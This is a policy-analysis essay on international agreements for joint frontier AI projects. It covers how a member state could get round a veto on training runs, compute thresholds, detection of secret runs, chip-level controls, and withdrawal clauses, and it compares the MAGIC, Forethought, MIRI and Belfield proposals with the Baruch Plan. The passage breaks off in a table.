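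Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic. They point to European plans for five sites with at least 100,000 chips each. By the calculation above, those sites could together finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 58 days. They also cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as developers that got close to the frontier with much less money. But they describe those developers' models as "below but comparable to" frontier models, and a developer in that position would not have matched a blocked run. They accept that keeping up would probably require significantly more investment.

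Leicht has doubts about the premises too. Models somewhat behind the frontier may be good enough, the United States may turn out to be a more reliable supplier than it now seems, or a different technical approach may make today's large clusters less important. Leicht acknowledges that readers may take the plan as proof that it could never work. Unless such a coalition forms, the middle powers are unlikely to limit how far a veto can slow AI.

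### What a member takes home

A member of a joint project would not start from nothing, though. After a block, it might have experienced staff, knowledge of the project's methods, chips on its territory and perhaps a copy of the project's latest weights. Suppose that it would otherwise need 12 months to build a data centre, 6 months of experiments to find a good training method and 3 months for the run itself. The first figure is Finke's for a gigawatt site, and the other two are assumptions made here. If the steps follow one another, the time to match the blocked run is:

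| What the member has | What it still has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | Build, experiment and train | 21 months |
| Staff and know-how | Build and train | 15 months |
| Staff, know-how and enough chips | Train | 3 months |
| All of these and the latest weights | Finish the training | Less than 3 months |

If this member were the best developer free to continue, a 12-month block would delay the frontier by the full 12 months in the first two cases and by 3 months in the third.

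Staff may be less willing to move than governments hope. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, and suggest that middle powers could call many of them home. But Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, partly because Chinese laboratories lack the computing power to let researchers try new ideas. Researchers in a blocked project might also be frustrated if they couldn't try new ideas, and would be most likely to leave for a member that had chips ready for them.

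Those who did return would know which experiments had failed as well as which had worked. That would help most in a country with few chips, because members could use the project's results at home without repeating its experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how developers with little computing power struggle to run experiments, and discusses whether talent and distillation can make up for the shortage.

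Chips on a member's soil save the most time in the example, so their location matters. If the project put a million chips at one site, the host country could take the site over and run 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days. If the project spread them evenly over ten countries, each member acting alone would need about 290 days.

Copied weights would let a member skip the early stages of training. Models are first trained on text, which developers call pre-training, and then improved through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. Many future vetoes may therefore concern further training of an existing model. A member with that model's weights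 could continue training from the point where a veto stopped the project.

A middle power could therefore match the blocked model with one training run instead of years of work at the frontier, which is a much smaller task than the one Leicht describes. That run is projected to cost $2.8 billion in 2027, which a large European state could probably afford if it could get the chips.

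## What would members have to promise not to do outside the project?

Members would have to promise that nobody on their territory, including companies and the government itself, will carry out a training run that the project has blocked. The promise would also have to specify how large an outside run can be before it needs permission, who can give that permission, and who can punish a member that goes ahead without it. Governments first negotiated over terms like these in 1946, for atomic energy.

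### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work dangerous to world security, and license and inspect all other atomic work. Most of the plan came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a State Department committee and its advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had finished that March.

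The report divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. Only the authority would mine uranium, enrich it or produce plutonium, because each of these could lead to a bomb. Nations could keep safer work, such as making radioactive isotopes for medicine. Because only the authority could enrich uranium, a national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its owner intended. A simpler arrangement would have let nations run enrichment plants and promise not to make bombs, but inspectors would then have had to work out what each plant was really for.

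Baruch's plan also barred any state from using a veto to escape punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto the Council's decisions, so without this rule the United States or the Soviet Union could have blocked any action against itself. A veto over punishment lets forbidden work continue, which is the opposite effect of a veto over a training run.

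The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and objected to the order of the steps. The United States would have disposed of its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet counterproposal would have banned and destroyed all bombs first. In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union and never took effect. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

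The comparison with AI is imperfect because an enrichment plant has few uses, while a data centre can train a frontier model one month and serve ordinary customers the next. For this reason, most proposals for AI limit the size of training runs and leave data centres under national or private control.

### Four proposals for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis came closest to Baruch's idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposed one highly secure international facility as the only place in the world that could develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.) Forethought's draft treaty, by the philosopher William MacAskill, would create a joint project called "Intelsat for AGI".

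The other two differ more from Baruch's plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would halt frontier training everywhere and has no joint project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together.

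| Proposal | Whom it binds | Largest outside run that needs no permission | Who can permit a larger one | Would a veto inside also stop the run at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Signatory states and developers on their territory | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody named | Yes |
| Forethought | Member countries, and perhaps their companies | 10²⁷ FLOP | The project, apparently by simple majority | Not in the United States |
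| The MIRI draft | All parties and developers on their territory | 10²² FLOP | Up to 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors together; above that, a technical body | No joint project, but the United States or China could block a large run in any party's territory |
| Belfield | Developers, through the supply of chips | No fixed size | Whoever allocates the chips | Only if the developer lacks chips |

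### Do the promises cover companies?

The promise would have to cover everyone in a member's jurisdiction, not only its government, or the fastest way around a veto would stay open. Under the MIRI draft, each party agrees not to carry out runs above the limits or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. Under MAGIC, signatories would order cloud providers to prevent large runs and would check one another's enforcement.

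Forethought's note is less clear, because it words the promise in three ways. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In the fuller proposal, they agree to stop training frontier models "for AI R&D", which could leave them free to train for other purposes. In the treaty text, member countries agree to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight. That version doesn't mention runs by companies, so a government could claim it had kept its promise while a company on its territory trained a model the project had blocked.

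Under the note's proposal, companies worth more than $1 trillion could also become members, but the treaty text binds only member countries. A company could therefore buy a share of the project's profits and argue that the limit didn't apply to it. Using the MIRI wording would fix this.

The MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States and China both paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft therefore aims for global participation and would deny AI chips to states that stay out.

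### How low should the threshold be?

Forethought's proposed threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in MAGIC and the MIRI draft. The EUROPA model described earlier, at an estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be 36 times the limit under MAGIC or the MIRI draft, but Europe could train it without permission under Forethought's draft. The million chips that would need 29 days to reach Forethought's threshold could reach the lower one in 42 minutes.

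The higher threshold would be easier for governments to accept because it would not restrict most of today's industry. But members could keep strong national programs just below it, which would shorten the project's lead over them. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as developers find better methods. At that rate, a member that keeps its promise and trains at 10²⁷ FLOP could match a model trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP after 12 months, and one trained with 10²⁸ FLOP after about 25 months.

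MacAskill suggests margins of three and ten times for the project's own runs. If the others were already training at the limit, a veto on the project's next run could slow the frontier by no more than one or two years, even if every member complied. The trend is an average, so the actual delay could be much shorter. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone provided roughly two years of progress.

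A threshold therefore has to fall over time to have the same effect. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend lowering it as methods improve, while Forethought's draft lets the project decide whether to raise or lower it.

### Training that starts from an existing model

A limit on the size of a training run could also miss a member that takes home a copy of the project's latest model and only has to finish training it. Forethought's treaty text sets a single figure and doesn't specify whether the computing power the project has already used to train the model counts towards it.

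The MIRI draft sets a separate limit for models that existed before the agreement. Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train one further. The researchers explain that 50 to 100 models had already passed the main limit by mid-2025, and that anyone can download many of them. Governments can't take back downloaded copies, but they can limit how much anyone improves them.

The knowledge that members take home is harder to restrict. Hausenloy and colleagues propose contracts barring scientists from similar work after they leave, and would vet the project's research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. The MIRI draft goes further and would ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Its inspectors would also check that permitted training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP use only methods on an approved list.

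Restrictions on research would burden members the most, since they would affect universities and small firms that could never carry out a frontier training run. But a promise to avoid only large runs would let a member improve its methods during a long block and then match the project with runs below the threshold.

### Who can permit a run at home?

A member that votes to block a run for safety reasons will want to know whether another member can get permission to do the same run elsewhere. Under MAGIC, runs above the upper threshold are "prohibited by default", and the proposal names nobody who could lift the ban. If the project can't show that its models are safe, it stops building and waits, and the work remains illegal outside the project in every country that has signed.

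Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, though, so it is unclear which governments could stop the project or restart it. They also set aside political feasibility and the details of enforcing a ban. A government could hardly agree to end all frontier work at home before knowing how much say it would have in the only laboratory still allowed to do it.

Under the MIRI draft, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, approve it in writing. Either inspector could stop a French company from training a language model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and France would have no vote. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement's technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto them.

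This is the only one of the four proposals in which a veto clearly applies to national programs. A government can block a training run in a rival's data centre as well as in a shared one. In return, every party except the two largest gives up control over its own mid-sized training runs.

Belfield would not ban training runs outside the partnership. The partnership would get the newest AI chips first, and eventually perhaps all of them. Once it had trained a frontier model, it would sell the chips to licensed users. Private developers could join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to countries that don't follow international safety rules.

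Controlling new chips does little about the ones companies already own. Belfield argues that chips go out of date within years or even months, so a developer that can't buy new ones soon falls behind. That may be true in a fast race. But if the partnership has stopped, an outside company needs to complete only one training run, and it can do that with older chips if it uses more of them.

The allies in Belfield's partnership would also have no formal veto. Every voting system he considers risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects Washington to consult its allies and then decide by itself. The allies could object or leave. Because Washington would decide for the partnership, it could also block a joint run and let an American company keep enough chips to do the work alone.

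### The votes in Forethought's draft

Forethought's draft seems to offer allies more, though much depends on how one reads its voting rules. Votes are allocated by ownership share in the project. The United States receives 52%, and the other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) share 15%. Another 10% is for all countries in good standing, and other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

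An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States can pass or block one alone. Major decisions need two thirds. The treaty text lists nine of these, including which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, how to amend the treaty and how to enforce it. Starting a training run inside the project isn't on the list, and neither is approving one outside it. (The project's safety policy also needs two thirds, so allies might be able to write conditions for new runs into that.)

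Read literally, these rules let the United States veto a run inside the project and then approve the same run at home. The United States could probably also raise the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold, because the project sets that figure and the text doesn't classify changing it as a major decision.

Suppose instead that Britain, Germany and Japan think a joint run is unsafe and the United States wants to proceed. The three can't outvote the United States. They might stop the run with the kill switches the proposal gives every founder, but those work only in the project's data centres. The United States could then use its 52% to approve an American run. It would have to accept oversight of the training, but the proposal doesn't specify who would do the checks.

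Other members would face a much stricter rule. Japan could not train above the threshold without American consent. If China joined, as the draft encourages it to, it would let Washington refuse its training runs without gaining the power to refuse American ones. It is hard to see why Beijing would accept this.

So the promise would be weakest for the United States, the only country that could repeat a blocked run almost at once.

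#### What if approval needs two thirds?

Allies could argue that approving an outside run is part of enforcing the treaty, and enforcement counts as a major decision. The United States would then need two thirds of the votes, but the draft is unclear about which equity carries voting rights. Companies can own equity but can't vote with it. Countries in good standing may have no vote either, because they receive their 10% without investing, and board seats go to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

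| Equity that votes | Total | US share of votes | Further equity the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If all equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a decision, and the other eight founders together hold 15. The nine founders would therefore have a third of a point to spare. If one of the eight refused, the United States would need support from other shareholders. The summary supports the reading that all equity carries votes, because it gives the United States "52% of votes" and not only 52% of equity.

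If only the founders' equity votes, the United States holds 52 of 67 points, about 78%, and can make every major decision alone. The project might well start this way, because none of the 23% would have been sold yet and unsold shares presumably don't vote. Even if the countries in good standing also voted, the United States would then have just over two thirds of the vote. It would keep control if companies, which can't vote, later bought most of the shares.

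As a further safeguard, the summary requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, whatever their equity. With nine founders, six must agree, so any four can block a decision. Four average founders other than the United States would together own about 7.5% of the equity, but they could block the United States, which would own 52%. The treaty text omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes.

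If all equity votes, making enforcement a major decision would also let the United States block any penalty for its own unauthorised run. The other shareholders have 48% between them, so they can't reach the required two thirds without the United States, and the treaty text doesn't stop an accused member from voting. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto over punishment.

MacAskill writes that the specifics of his proposal are almost certainly wrong, and he gives the United States a majority because he doubts that it would join otherwise. The treaty could close most of the gap by listing outside runs and changes to the threshold as major decisions, restoring the founders' rule, and excluding an accused member from the vote on its own case. Washington would then need five other founders to agree before it could repeat a blocked run, which would also give it less reason to sign.

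### A veto can also keep a limit loose

Members may also disagree about the limit itself. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts only 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each block it there.

Suppose the head of the technical body cuts the main limit from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to offset a year of better training methods. If either country refuses to confirm the cut, the limit goes back up after 30 days. Developers could then train models that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. After two years of refusals, the figure would be 9 × 10²⁴. A fixed limit therefore becomes looser each year as methods improve. The draft's ban on research is meant to slow that improvement, so the limit would loosen less if the ban worked.

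*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate version on the website If Anyone Builds It, avoids this problem. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and none has a veto. A simple majority can keep an emergency cut in force. An exception for a run above 10²⁴ FLOP needs a two-thirds majority, so six members can block it. Tightening the limit therefore takes fewer votes than granting an exception to it. The two-country version would probably appeal more to Washington and Beijing, because neither could be outvoted under it.

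The same version is more permissive about mid-sized runs. If the international agency doesn't respond to a proposed run within 30 days, the run counts as approved unless the agency extends the deadline. In the two-country version, a run can't start until both inspectors have signed.

Members could keep their vetoes and still avoid the drift if the limit fell automatically. The treaty might, for example, cut the limit to a third of its level each year unless every council member agreed to keep it unchanged. A single cautious member could then use its veto to let the cut go ahead, so any member that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade all the others.

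### What governments have promised so far

No government appears to have made such a parallel commitment. The United States and China, whose promises would matter most, have so far agreed mainly to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

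CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said it led China by a year or more and gave this as a reason not to open up American work. But a long lead also makes a pause safer, because if his estimate is right, American companies could stop for a year before China caught up.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says more generally that Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.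 Neither account mentions a limit on training, and an army could keep the military promise while its country trained models of any size.

Washington has been more willing to restrict China's AI work than its own. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes. None of these controls requires the United States to slow its own AI work.

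The San Francisco Declaration is about supply chains, so it is not a promise of restraint either. Supply-chain cooperation usually helps participants get the chips and materials they need, which would make it easier to continue at home after a veto. Such cooperation could support a parallel commitment only if access to chips depended on respecting a limit, as it would under Belfield's chip agreement.

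The MIRI researchers don't expect governments to accept a full halt at once. Their draft comes with a staged plan that begins with confidence-building and transparency, and the new incident channel could be a small step of that kind. Next, both governments would disclose large training runs before they start, which neither has offered to do.

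## What would keep a member from breaking that promise or leaving?

A member that has promised not to repeat a blocked training run could still repeat it in secret, or leave the agreement and repeat it openly. A secret run works only if it finishes before the other members notice and respond. A member that leaves has to be able to train alone, and the exit rules have to let it start soon enough.

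### Noticing a secret run in time

How long the other members have to respond depends mainly on how many chips the member uses. Meta's Llama 3 trained for at least 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). A larger training run can take less time if the developer has enough chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a million chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days.

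The others also need time to act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives an accused country 5 days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then calls for an inspection, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Suppose the council takes a week to decide and the inspectors need another week to confirm the violation and have the chips switched off. Stopping the run then takes 20 days from the first suspicion:

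| Secret run | Time to finish | Last day on which noticing it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 chips | 290 days | Day 270 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP on 300,000 chips | 96 days | Day 76 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP on a million chips | 29 days | Day 9 |
| The last tenth of that run on a million chips, from copied weights | 3 days | None |

If the others become suspicious after 60 days, they can stop the runs on 100,000 and 300,000 chips, but the run on a million chips will have finished a month earlier. The 60 days are only an illustration, because nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long the others would take to notice.

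A member that has to build a new site first gives the others at least 4 more months to respond, judging by the fastest construction so far. Construction is also easier to see. Teague and colleagues found that satellite images reveal most while a site is being built or repaired, though they studied data centres on the seabed. A member that uses an existing data centre skips construction, and satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a forbidden model. For the United States, whose companies already have the chips, the promise would therefore depend on inspectors or monitoring equipment inside known data centres.

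Hidden sites matter more for countries with fewer declared chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, and cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. That is few enough to check, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that well-hidden sites with strong security would be hard to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

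A site just small enough to escape detection by satellite would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only three days to reach 10²⁴, the upper limit in the MIRI draft. A low limit is therefore much harder to police. But breaking it would not by itself undo a veto, because a model trained with so little compute is well behind the frontier. Leakage depends on whether a member can match the blocked model before anyone notices.

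The MIRI draft's inspection rule also has a gap, because a surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council and the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving inspectors continuous access to declared chips and offering asylum to whistleblowers. A large training run needs many people to keep it going (Llama 3's chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days), and any of them might report it.

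#### What early detection changes

Early detection also reduces what a member can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models two rival powers that have agreed to restrain AI. If one breaks the agreement and the other finds out, both race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth *v*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *p* is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that whoever cheats first wins, then cheating pays when:

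(1 − *p*) × *w* × *v* > 1

Suppose a government values winning 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. If detection is slow and cheating gives it a 75% chance of winning, it does better by cheating unless the risk of catastrophe is above about 11%. If detection is fast enough to cut that chance to 50%, it does better by keeping the agreement, even with no risk of catastrophe. A government that valued winning 2.5 times as much as the agreement would still cheat at a 50% chance unless it put the risk above 20%.

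The model leaves out an important case, in which a member discovers a secret run late and decides that it can't stop the run. MIRI warns that such a country might abandon the agreement and start racing too.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better training methods weaken a fixed threshold, but how fast is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given ability halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, a given amount of computing power can do after a year what 1.8 to 5.3 times as much could do before. The MIRI draft's figure of three times is near the middle of that range.

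For a member that keeps its promise and trains at home exactly at the threshold, the time needed to match a blocked model therefore varies widely:

| Computing power needed halves every | Blocked run is 3 times the threshold | Blocked run is 10 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 22 months | 47 months |
| 8 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 5 months | 8 months | 17 months |

A 12-month block on a run three times the threshold would therefore stay effective throughout at the two slower rates. At the fastest rate, the member could legally match the blocked model after 8 months. Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023, so their range of rates may be too slow if AI systems now speed up the search for better methods.

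Better training methods also make secret runs harder to catch. A model that takes 100,000 chips 290 days to train today would take the same chips 55 to 160 days with the methods of a year from now, leaving other members much less time to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden sites is the first form of enforcement to fail. They think tracking new chips and monitoring known data centres would hold up better.

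Members would need to know what a given amount of training can now achieve before they could judge how far to lower the threshold each year. The MIRI draft would have its technical body test newly trained models to find out. But a lower threshold would cover smaller sites, which inspectors are most likely to miss.

### Making it impossible to train alone

Members could rely less on detection if none of them could complete a frontier training run without the others. The proposals would create this dependence by dividing control of the data centres, the model's weights or the chips.

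Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that let the founders shut down any of it. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree before anyone could use them. This would protect against a member taking the latest model home and finishing its training there.

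Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests dividing the weights using Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard cryptographic method. Suppose two people must cooperate to recover a secret number. Someone draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person a different point on the line. Together they can redraw the line and read off the number, but neither can learn anything about the number alone, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Requiring six people takes a curve that can only be redrawn from six points. The secret could be the key that decrypts the weights, in which case any four of the nine founders could keep the model locked by withholding their points.

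A divided key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. The project has to decrypt them to use or train the model, so its data centres would still need strong security at those times. A divided key also can't stop a member from training a new model from scratch.

#### Could the host seize the computing power?

The country with the most computing power on its territory could send in troops or police to seize it. Forethought raises this objection to its own design and offers the kill switches and encrypted weights as protection against the United States. If the United States seized its half of a million-chip project, the other founders could disable the chips and withhold the weights. If they failed to disable the chips in time, the United States would have 500,000 of them, enough to complete a new 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 58 days.

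MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States might well reject shared kill switches. Under a milder version, each founder would own part of the project's chips and could destroy only that part. If ownership followed equity, the eight other founders could together destroy 15% of the chips, and the United States would keep its own 52%. That could leave the United States with fewer chips after a seizure, but it wouldn't prevent one.

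Other arrangements would make a seizure harder. The MIRI researchers suggest moving important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's large data centres, though their draft requires neither measure.

Even a perfect defence of the project's own data centres would leave most American chips uncovered. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States has about 14 million H100 equivalents, and companies or agencies outside a million-chip project would own nearly all of them. To stop a blocked run from going ahead on those chips, the shared controls would have to cover them too.

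#### Chips that need other countries' consent

The hardware paper proposes chips that could do this. Each would contain a tamper-resistant processor that checks computations against a set of rules, such as a ban on training above a certain size without approval. The chip would accept new rules only if enough governments had signed them cryptographically. That could mean all of them or a set number, such as five of seven.

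Here too, the effect of a veto depends on what happens when governments can't agree. In the paper's basic design, each set of rules expires after a period such as three months. The chips then lock unless the governments approve new rules or enough governments, perhaps a majority, extend the old ones. The extension is meant to prevent one government from holding everyone's chips hostage.

The paper also considers leaving that power in place, so that AI development could proceed only if every major government agreed to let the chips keep running. It suggests that this might be justified because AI could affect, and possibly endanger, all of humanity. The arrangement would be most practical if engineers could separate the chips used for research from those that run finished models, so that a veto on research didn't also shut down the AI systems that hospitals and companies use.

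For the same reason, the paper proposes a fallback called a baseline ruleset. When the current rules expired, chips would return to a stricter set that always allowed small computations and might allow most uses other than research. A government that lost a vote, or blocked one, could then keep its everyday AI services. According to the paper, this should make *k*-of-*n* voting easier to accept, but major states probably would not tolerate being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. The paper also describes the fallback as technically very difficult in early versions of the chips.

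If it worked, a universal veto of this kind would prevent leakage among the members because it would stop their home programs as well as the joint project. But nearly all existing chips lack the necessary processor, so members would have to monitor or retire them. A country that makes its own chips could gradually produce unrestricted ones. According to the paper, the others would probably have time to react, and no country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

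Binding chips also create a new danger, because a country that secretly found a way around the controls could free its own chips and then refuse to sign new rules for everyone else's. The others might need a long time to remove their restrictions. An agreement based on monitoring would therefore probably be more stable, according to the paper, since members could respond to cheating at once.

### Leaving openly

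Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, though a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving too. Finke thinks the most likely change of this kind would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

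Finke recommends a 5-year agreement that lets a member withdraw after extraordinary events with 4 months' notice. He chose this notice period so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of a non-member that was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. In his scenario, the non-member has just started building a data centre, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about 4 months to build. A 4-month notice period is at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so most require longer notice. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required 3 months, and the Paris climate agreement requires a year.

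This reasoning protects a member that wants to leave because of an outsider. It doesn't show that 4 months would protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. Unless the treaty forbids it, a departing member can use the notice period to build data centres and test methods on small models. If *N* is the notice period, *P* the time needed to prepare and *R* the length of the run, the member matches the blocked model after:

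the longer of *N* and *P*, plus *R*

With the 3-month run and the 6 months of experiments assumed earlier, this gives:

| What the departing member has | Time to prepare | No notice | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, know-how and chips | None | 3 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| Staff and know-how, and can build in 4 months | 4 months | 7 months | 7 months | 15 months |
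| Staff and know-how, and can build in 12 months | 12 months | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| None of these | 18 months | 21 months | 21 months | 21 months |

A notice period delays a departing member only if it lasts longer than the member needs to prepare. Four months' notice would slow the United States, which already has its chips, but not a country that needs four months or more to build a data centre. Four months may be too short even for the United States. If it gave notice on the day of a veto, it could match the blocked model after seven months, well before a 12-month block ended. With 12 months' notice, the project could restart before the United States caught up.

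Japan prepared in this way under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons and required two years' notice to withdraw. This is only an analogy, but the treaty also limited the size of something countries had not yet built. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and, while the limits still applied, designed the battleship *Yamato* at nearly twice the permitted size. It began building the ship in November 1937, ten months after the limits lapsed.

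A member might also give notice before it had decided to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. When it withdrew again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many other parties have never recognised the withdrawal. An AI treaty could require a member that cancels its notice to serve the full notice period if it gives notice again.

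The MIRI draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time it must remove its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or permanently disable them, under the other members' supervision. A country that kept its staff and know-how would still need at least 27 months, made up of 12 months of notice, at least 12 months of rebuilding and a 3-month training run. It would probably need longer, since the remaining members would refuse to sell it chips. They could also impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack its data centres if it tried to build superintelligence.

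The researchers say that these terms go beyond any withdrawal clause they readily found in earlier treaties, and acknowledge that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce. It is hard to imagine the United States destroying most of the world's AI chips to leave a treaty. It might keep them and accept the penalties.

Finke also argues that members should be able to withdraw, because they become more likely to violate an agreement if it takes away too much of their sovereignty. But he would recommend omitting the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The case for letting members leave at short notice therefore weakens as more of the capable countries join.

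## Do frequent vetoes push members out or keep them in?

Frequent vetoes would probably push out members that want to train new models and could do so alone, and keep in members that want to slow down. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from bargaining theory and other international organisations.

### Exit and voice

Members of an organisation that disappoints them can leave, or they can stay and try to change it. Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, called these responses exit and voice. He at first assumed that exit generally placed no burden on members unless they felt loyal, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money.

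In a joint AI project, by contrast, voice would often be easier than exit. A veto is a very strong form of voice, and casting one takes only a vote. Leaving could mean losing the project's chips and models, serving a notice period and facing sanctions. But a veto helps only members that want to stop something. A member that wants a run to go ahead can argue and bargain, but it can't force the run through. If others keep blocking its runs, exit may be its only remaining option.

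The same vetoes can affect two members very differently. Suppose a project considers ten training runs and one cautious member vetoes five of them. A member that wanted all ten loses half, while the cautious member gets exactly the runs it wanted. Whether vetoes push a member out therefore depends less on how many are cast than on whether the same member keeps losing.

A cautious member has more reason to leave when it can't block anything. Huysmans (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, argues that states joining a diverse federation may insist on a right to leave, especially if they will have no veto over policy changes. Huysmans explains the EU's withdrawal clause, Article 50, this way. A government worried about AI might similarly accept strict exit terms in return for a veto.

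### When would a blocked member leave?

A simple rule, worked out here and not taken from the literature, shows how many vetoes a member might tolerate. Suppose all members have promised not to do frontier work at home. *G* is what a member gains from a joint run, *N* is what it would gain from a national run after leaving, and *C* is the cost of leaving, spread over those national runs. Other members block a share *q* of the joint runs it wants. The member stays while:

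(1 − *q*) × *G* ≥ *N* − *C*

A member that values a joint run at 10 and a national run at 6 leaves once others block more than 40% of its joint runs, if leaving carries no penalty. If leaving carries a penalty of 2 per run, the member stays until they block more than 60%.

A member that leaves also loses its power to block others. If that power is worth *V* per run, *V* belongs on the left-hand side of the rule:

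| Member | Joint run | National run | Cost of leaving | Value of blocking others | Leaves when others block more than |
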